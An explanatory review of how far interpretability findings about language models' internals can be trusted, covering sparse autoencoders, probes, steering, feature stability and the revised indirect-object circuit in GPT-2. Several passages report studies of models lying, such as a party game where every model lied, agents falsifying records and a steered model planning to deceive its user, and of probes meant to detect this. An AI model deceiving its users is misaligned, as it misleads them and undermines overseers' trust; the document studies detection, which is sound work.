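# How much weight an interpretability finding deserves, given the field's record of revised claims

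## What does a claim about a model's insides say, and what supports it?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, holds billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and no engineer decided what any one of them is for. Interpretability researchers record the network's internal activity while it processes text, alter parts of it, and report what they think the parts do. Companies and governments have an interest in these reports because a reliable view of the inside could, for instance, expose a model that misleads its users. But later work has narrowed, replaced or dropped several of the best-known findings, and some of the criticisms have needed correction too. How far to trust a new report depends first on exactly what the researchers claim.

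A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers link to a concept. The claim "this feature represents deception" can mean at least four things: the pattern is active when the model processes text about deception, an observer can tell from the internal activity whether deception is taking place, changing the pattern changes how the model behaves, or the model itself uses the pattern to compute its answer. A feature can fit one of these descriptions and not another, and researchers need different experiments to support each.

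### The parts and the tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At every layer it has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. If the model is given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the later layers use the activations for the last word from the middle layers to produce "Paris". A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Researchers found single neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to particular objects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of meaning.

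Researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over requests that a model refuses, then subtract the average over requests that it answers. The result points from "answer" towards "refuse". The term "feature" now most often means a direction that is supposed to stand for a concept. Networks seem to hold many more features than they have neurons, because they can use directions that are almost at right angles to one another. This hypothesis is called superposition.

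A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate the features mixed together in a model's activations. It approximates a list of activations x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a candidate feature direction from a large dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature in x. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the strengths that pushes most of them to zero. In the best-known application, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the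 activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes heads in the language model BERT that pick out the direct objects of verbs. It also describes pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the pair makes "B" more likely. Such a pair is a small circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also requires the subset to be minimal and causally sufficient to reproduce the behaviour.

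Most of the evidence comes from four tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. For example, a probe trained on the activations for a few thousand film reviews, each labelled favourable or hostile, learns to tell the two apart. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

With the other tools, researchers alter the model while it runs. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set features to zero one at a time. Removing the features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers weakened the correct answer, "Sacramento", most. In activation patching, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" and store the activations. They then run the Eiffel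 Tower sentence again, replacing one of its activations with the corresponding one from the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that activation affects the answer. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or holding a feature at a level it would not normally reach. When Templeton and colleagues held a "sycophantic praise" feature at five times its observed maximum, the model effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

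### Four readings of one sentence

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy, and illustrated each with passages from among the twenty that activated it most strongly. These passages are evidence that the features are active on text about deception, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that naming features from their strongest examples creates a false sense of security, since most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

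Text about deception is also different from an act of deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had 38 models play a party game in which lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined SAE features for Gemma, a family of models from Google. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one for secrecy was reliably active. The study is small, and the researchers call it preliminary. Templeton and colleagues had warned a year earlier that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are separate things.

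The claim that deception can be read off a model's activations needs support from a probe. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. When set to flag 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. However, Gemini produced the runs, and the researchers replayed them to GLM-4.7-Flash to get the activations. The probe therefore detected how a second model responds to a falsified record, which is not direct evidence of what happened inside the model that did the falsifying.

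Templeton and colleagues showed that changing a secrecy feature changes behaviour. When they held it at five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote out a plan to lie to the user. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines "deception features" by this kind of control. It lists 112 features that, when steered, flipped the model between revealing a secret key and withholding it. It is unclear how much such a list would overlap with a list of features that respond to stories about con men, because a feature that changes a behaviour may not have a label that matches it. In another of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, the model was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed that it had. Raising a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas made it reveal the word. Conversely, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features with deception-related labels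 in Llama 3.3 70B and the model kept lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

The remaining claim, "the model uses the feature to compute its answer", is what people usually hear. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Decodability is Not Causality* on a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer deceptively. The researchers broke the probe into SAE features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe, then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12% of their features. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked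 the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so there is better evidence that features high on both lists have more effect than there is for how much more. Strong activity doesn't reliably show that the model uses a feature either. In the Kobe Bryant example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, though Templeton and colleagues admit that they partly cherry-picked this example.

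Philosophers and neuroscientists have drawn similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the concepts of representation across several fields into three levels: a state that carries information, a state whose information is usable, and a state that the system actually uses. They argue that none is more correct than the others, since each serves a different kind of research. Harding (2023) proposed a stricter test for language models. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases it, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions similar to the first two and rejects the one about error. Researchers have not agreed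 on one meaning of "representation", so readers have to guess which one a paper is using when it doesn't specify.

### Three levels of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this one case, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their worked example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a request.

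Suppose a researcher finds that the activations at some layer predict which prompts a model refuses. This is an association, p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activations. It supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. A text label for an SAE feature also describes only an association, however well it predicts when the feature will be active.

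Next the researcher replaces h with a value she chooses, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), and the refusal rate changes. This intervention supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the place is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may produce refusal equally well, and the replacement can act through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The experiment also doesn't predict what will happen with a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

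At the counterfactual level, the question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it did not refuse. An answer holds for that one run. Joshi and colleagues think most claims the field calls "counterfactual" are really claims about interventions, because a true counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. This part of their scheme is open to dispute, because a researcher can rerun a network's computation exactly, so she can change one activation on one prompt and observe the result. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their point is stronger for concepts. We can't determine whether the model would have refused *had it recognised the request as harmful* until someone specifies which activations amount to recognising harm.

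### The result and the reading

A published finding has two parts, a measured result and an interpretation. The measured result is what the researchers did, to which model, on which prompts, and what number came out. The interpretation is the sentence that explains what the number means, and it is where verbs such as "represents", "encodes" and "controls" belong. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment shows how a result can be misinterpreted. On 800 statements, removing 16 features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The features had been pushing the model towards "True", and without them it leaned towards "False". This does not show that the researchers had removed the model's deceptiveness, because its accuracy under the instruction to deceive, 40%, did not rise.

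Most later revisions in this field change how a result is interpreted but leave the result itself intact. One reason is that authors often choose strong verbs. In a pilot survey by Joshi and colleagues, about half of the claims allowed a stronger interpretation than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues also ask whether someone who finds a "deception feature" has discovered something in the model or invented a useful fiction for predicting and steering it. Successful steering doesn't settle the question because it is compatible with both.

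Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the inference from a result to its interpretation into five steps. In a study of deception, researchers should first ask whether a single feature is the right thing to study, or whether the pattern lies across many neurons or in a circuit. Second, they should show that the model uses the information. Third, they should find out what job the feature does, since many different jobs could produce the same change in behaviour. Fourth, they should work out how it depends on other components. Fifth, they should check what stays the same across conditions and across separately trained networks. Choices of measurement affect every step, and a study may complete only one or two of the steps.

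Showing that a component matters does not establish what it does, and this gap is easy to underrate. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, yet singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. A similar problem arises in language models. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the damage and the repair.

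### What counts as a revision

Later work can change a claim in four ways, some of which weaken it much more than others. A claim is overturned when later evidence contradicts it. Researchers studying image networks once tended to assume that a neuron that responded selectively to one category was important to the network's task. Hu and colleagues recount that Morcos and colleagues (2018) found selectivity to be a poor predictor of importance. Some individual neurons later passed causal tests, but the general inference from selectivity to importance did not hold.

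A narrowed claim still holds, but for fewer cases or in a weaker form. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs refusal in chat models, since removing it disables refusal and adding it produces refusal. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), this implied that refusal had one direction and one mechanism. Later studies found several independent directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a task on which steering along a "harmfulness" direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects. The original intervention results still stand, but these later findings contradict the idea that refusal is a single mechanism in one place.

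Sometimes a better account replaces the old one. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello and at first assumed that its features would record whether each square held a black or a white piece. The network did represent the board, but it tracked whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A claim can also be reinstated when the criticism that overturned it turns out to be too strong. Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models. Arad and colleagues (2025) then argued that SAEs steer well if the researcher selects the right features, which suggests that the criticism applied more to one way of using SAEs than to SAEs themselves. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

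## Which claims about features have been revised, and what survived?

The dispute over steering with SAEs is a late episode in a record that began with single neurons.

### One BERT neuron, three meanings

Researchers long interpreted a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. The method had worked on image networks, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT and sorted them by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears ranked near the top. For the same neuron, the top results were sentences beginning with dates when they used text from Wikipedia, and sentences about characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat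 when they used novels.

Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

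Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are probably close together and have something in common. Each dataset also fills its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences from Quora come from a different area than the furthest ones from Wikipedia. Annotators also contributed to the effect. One reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another reported 23 patterns in 40 directions.

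The study overturned labels based on top examples from one dataset, but not the idea that directions carry meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost none in all four. The words that showed the pattern most often were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which are much less specific than a label such as "song titles".

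### The board inside Othello-GPT

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from written records of games, without showing it a board. They trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Small non-linear probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% when trained on an untrained copy of the network. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal on that board. They concluded that the network had a non-linear model of the board.

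In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the Othello pieces as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours", and linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly. The labels matter because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. If it has a direction for "mine", activity along that direction means a black piece on Black's turn and a white piece on White's. A linear probe for "black" can't read the same direction with opposite signs on alternate moves, but a non-linear probe can combine the direction with whose turn it is.

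The replacement strengthened the original claim. It removed only the non-linearity, which came from the researchers' choice of labels. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher used the wrong labels for the property.

### What the sparse autoencoder papers claimed

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a small model to make two main claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer the model. Templeton and colleagues repeated both claims for Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. The evidence was texts that activate each feature, descriptions that a second language model wrote from such texts, and demonstrations of steering. In one demonstration, Claude answered "Walk" when asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, but suggested walking across the bridge when a feature for transit infrastructure was set to five times its maximum activation.

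Bricken and colleagues did not think that every feature stood for exactly one concept, and Templeton and colleagues thought that their 34 million features fell far short of a complete set. But many researchers went further and hoped that a large enough dictionary would list all of a network's true features, so that an inspector could go through the list and check, for instance, that the model would never lie. Most of the later revisions concern this hope.

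### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training, and a larger dictionary can split old features as well as add new ones. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features: one for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for passages that encode ordinary characters. This is called feature splitting. It makes features harder to count, but each of the three still has a sensible meaning.

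Absorption does more harm. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but training penalises each active feature, which favours building "starts with L" into the "lion" direction and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then seems to track words starting with L but misses some of them for no visible reason.

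*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied both effects on first-letter features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It used probes limited to a few SAE features each. If a probe with two features recognises words starting with L much better than a probe with one, the concept has split. This happened for L but not for N. Absorption was more common in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active features.

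Because of absorption, an inactive feature doesn't show that its concept is absent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. In the party game described earlier, deception features stayed inactive during most of the lies. Their labels may have been wrong, or more specific features may have absorbed them.

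### No single correct dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger hope testable by defining a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features, researchers moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If an added feature improved the smaller SAE's approximation of the activations, it supplied information the SAE lacked. If it made the approximation worse, it duplicated information already there. The researchers could roughly predict the outcome from the feature's cosine similarity to its closest match in the smaller SAE, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Features with a similarity below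 0.7 tended to help. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 features, and used about four for each. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked which of five features the pieces belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

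The training penalty on active features explains why such compounds appear. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe every combination, but a blue square needs two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty favours the nine, even though they contain no new information and hide the fact that colour and shape are separate.

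Incompleteness alone is a weak objection, since a larger dictionary can reduce it. The Einstein result is more serious because larger dictionaries have more room for compounds. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the breakdown is approximate. Leask and colleagues also studied two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to Templeton and colleagues' largest.

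### The same data with a different seed

Uniqueness is easier to test. SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary on the 160-million-parameter model Pythia, 42% were. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others.

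Many of the features without a partner had poor descriptions, but some were quite clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. They suspect that this shared seed explains part of the success of an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

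The result depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strength had more features in common, and earlier work with small dictionaries of this type on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) then narrowed the criticism in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The model, the dictionary size and the place in the network all differ, so the figures do not contradict each other.

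The unstable features also mattered less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features, the SAE's approximation got much worse, and so did GPT-2's predictions when they fed the approximation back into it. They removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often, and saw only a small effect. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

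Gerasimov and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. If a network uses many directions that all lie in one plane, two SAEs may both find the plane but choose different axes within it, so the plane reappears across runs even though the individual axes don't. They built an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly across seeds, while a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs spanned closely matching spaces.

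This explanation is plausible, but it may not cover every unstable feature, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The shared space is also large, so knowing that a feature lies in it is not very informative. By their measure of effective dimension, unstable features fill about 60% of the layer's dimensions, against 80% for stable ones. Even with longer training, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older penalty almost eliminated instability but gave a worse approximation. Stability also collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic descriptions of those features could still score well.

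Together, these studies overturn the claim that an SAE finds the single correct list of features, but they don't show that its features are arbitrary. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, and that broad groups of related features may persist where individual ones do not. It advises researchers to report stability across seeds whenever they evaluate an SAE.

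### Steering, in both directions

The claim that features can steer models has been the most contested. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making a model include a given concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, drawing on the labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

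Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The difference of averages, the method described earlier for refusal, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. The claim in the paper's title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" is accurate for these three methods but not for steering along the direction of a linear probe, which scored 0.098. When Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept, the difference of averages beat the SAE only 58.7% of the time.

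Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text. SAE features scored 0.695, where 0.5 is chance, and the difference of averages scored 0.942. When they used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, the SAE score rose to 0.917, so much of the gap in detection came from poor labels. Better selection did not help with steering, where the score stayed at 0.157. They wrote that the poor performance was partly a result of the automatic labels.

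Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features. A feature that is active on a word may not make the model produce that word. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to "primary". When they strengthened it, the output either did not change or, at high strength, repeated "school" as if the model had just read "primary". Strengthening a late-layer feature for "hair" made the model mention hair in a fluent sentence. To find features that affect output in this way, they strengthened each feature on a neutral prompt and measured whether the words linked to it became more likely. They call this measure the output score. The table gives results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the larger of the two models.

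| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, later rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, later rerun, high output score only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but it looks less impressive in the last three rows. In layer 31, most of the gain came before they selected any features. Their rerun of the same set-up scored higher, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judging model is inconsistent. Selection then raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. It did more in layer 20, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546. The final row also omits the concepts whose features failed the test, whereas the other methods' averages include every concept. It therefore shows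 how well SAEs steer when they have a suitable feature, while the original benchmark is closer to showing how well they steer towards a concept picked from the list.

*Steering LLMs?* made a further attempt in 2026, replacing the automatic labels with new ones based on data. It used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", to find SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag. It then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best 50 matches. A feature for China turned a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, into a guide to Beijing. A feature for alcohol led the model to translate "good evening" into French and then advise the user to drink responsibly. On several forums the scores were close to those of LoRA. The result also held for a layer held out of tuning.

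The researchers call their study a "partial rebuttal", which describes it better than its title does. Steering with SAEs still did worse than prompting. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and the researchers did not rerun LoRA on the new, simpler labels. Prompting improved with those labels, so LoRA might have too. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

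The original negative result was therefore too strong, but part of it survives. SAE features can steer much better than the first benchmark suggested when researchers choose and label them well, but no study here shows them beating a simple prompt. How to choose them is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best choice, and that including split features can help. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another 2026 comparison, in which the task was to make Llama answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features, but the two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

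### Detection tasks and a replication

Besides steering, SAEs might also be used to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on ordinary activations did this very well, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, while probes on SAE features did worse. New SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. As a result, the team cut back its basic research on SAEs, though it kept them as one tool among others. This evidence carries extra weight because the company had built the Gemma Scope SAEs and had reason to want SAEs to succeed.

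A similar correction happened with text classification. Some studies had reported that classifiers based on SAE features beat those based on raw activations, but according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the advantage shrank when other researchers used a better method of combining raw activations across tokens. This correction applies only to tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. Researchers can still browse an SAE's dictionary for concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't find because it needs labelled examples of a concept, such as harmful intent, to detect it.

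Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran the most direct test of the Anthropic work in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Claude 3 Sonnet's activations are private, so they repeated the main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results, extracting features and steering the model with them. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the context and how strongly they turned a feature up. Some features also activated on unexpected text, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They concluded that current methods often fall short of the reliability that safety-critical uses need.

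This narrows the steering claim, at least for Llama, because the demonstrations work in selected cases but not dependably. Whether the result applies equally to Claude depends on whether different models have similar features, as Ronge and colleagues openly assume. *Steering LLMs?* also reports that steering failed on Llama 3.1 8B after succeeding on Gemma, so the model or its particular SAEs may be part of the problem.

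### What still stands

The two original claims about SAEs survive in a modest form. Many SAE features respond to concepts that people recognise, and some change the model's output in the expected way. Researchers outside Anthropic have now found both in other models. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries appeared in nearly every run, and these features contributed most to the model's predictions.

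Researchers have reworded the stronger claims about features. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's output "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and reject the idea of a universal list of features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, which would make little sense if one size were correct. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic suggested in 2024 that automatic labels are only hypotheses about what a feature stands for. Gerasimov and colleagues' results point to another change, from single directions to groups of them, although finding meaningful directions inside an unstable group is still unsolved.

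Steering now has a smaller role too. *Steering LLMs?* calls it "controlled damage" to the model, of little use in a product but valuable in research for checking that a label fits what the feature does. Most of the surviving evidence is about what features respond to and what researchers can do with them. Much less of it addresses whether models compute with these features, which circuit research tries to establish.

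## Which claims about circuits have been revised, and what survived?

A circuit claim goes further than a feature claim because it assigns each part of the circuit a job in the task. The most frequently retested circuit claim concerns a simple sentence task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. They claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups, carry out this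 procedure.

| Group | Heads | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
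| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers favour |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They took a head's activations from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and inserted them along one route at a time, such as the route from that head to the final answer. If the answer got worse, the route mattered. They then looked for heads that fed into the ones they had found. They also checked some of the heads' roles separately. When they passed names directly through the weights of the three name movers, the same name came out among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

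They scored the whole circuit by its margin, meaning the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The full model's average margin was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three different names. The remaining circuit's margin was within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

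Wang and colleagues also reported where their account fell short. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone couldn't show which version was right. In their hardest test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model to see whether both got worse by the same amount. Both did when the heads were random or made up a whole group, but a worst-case search found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire original margin. The account also left out the model's layers of neurons, and the model couldn't do the task without the later ones.

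### Sentences with more than one repeated name

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The prediction was right, but the model still preferred "Mary" in the other 77% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with the three-step procedure, which would drop both names and have nothing left to output.

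*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by adding one or two mentions of Mary. The table gives the average margin in favour of "Mary".

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
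| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The isolated circuit did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to cut every route outside it. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the only route left into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The isolated circuit therefore can't detect when Mary is repeated too, and it always steers away from John. But in the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary".

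Nainani and colleagues then repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for each additional "Mary". These larger circuits reproduced a little over three quarters of the model's margin. The list of heads therefore survived the change of format, but the three-step procedure now applies only to sentences with a single repeated name. The new search used the same method as the old one, so it could have missed the same things.

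### Further training

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, changed the model instead of the sentences by training GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. They searched for the circuit again at several stages. The margin rose from 6.3 after one pass through the data to 26.8 after 100 passes. The original heads did the same jobs more strongly, and additional heads took on some of those jobs. One backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, which is surprising because they work against the right answer.

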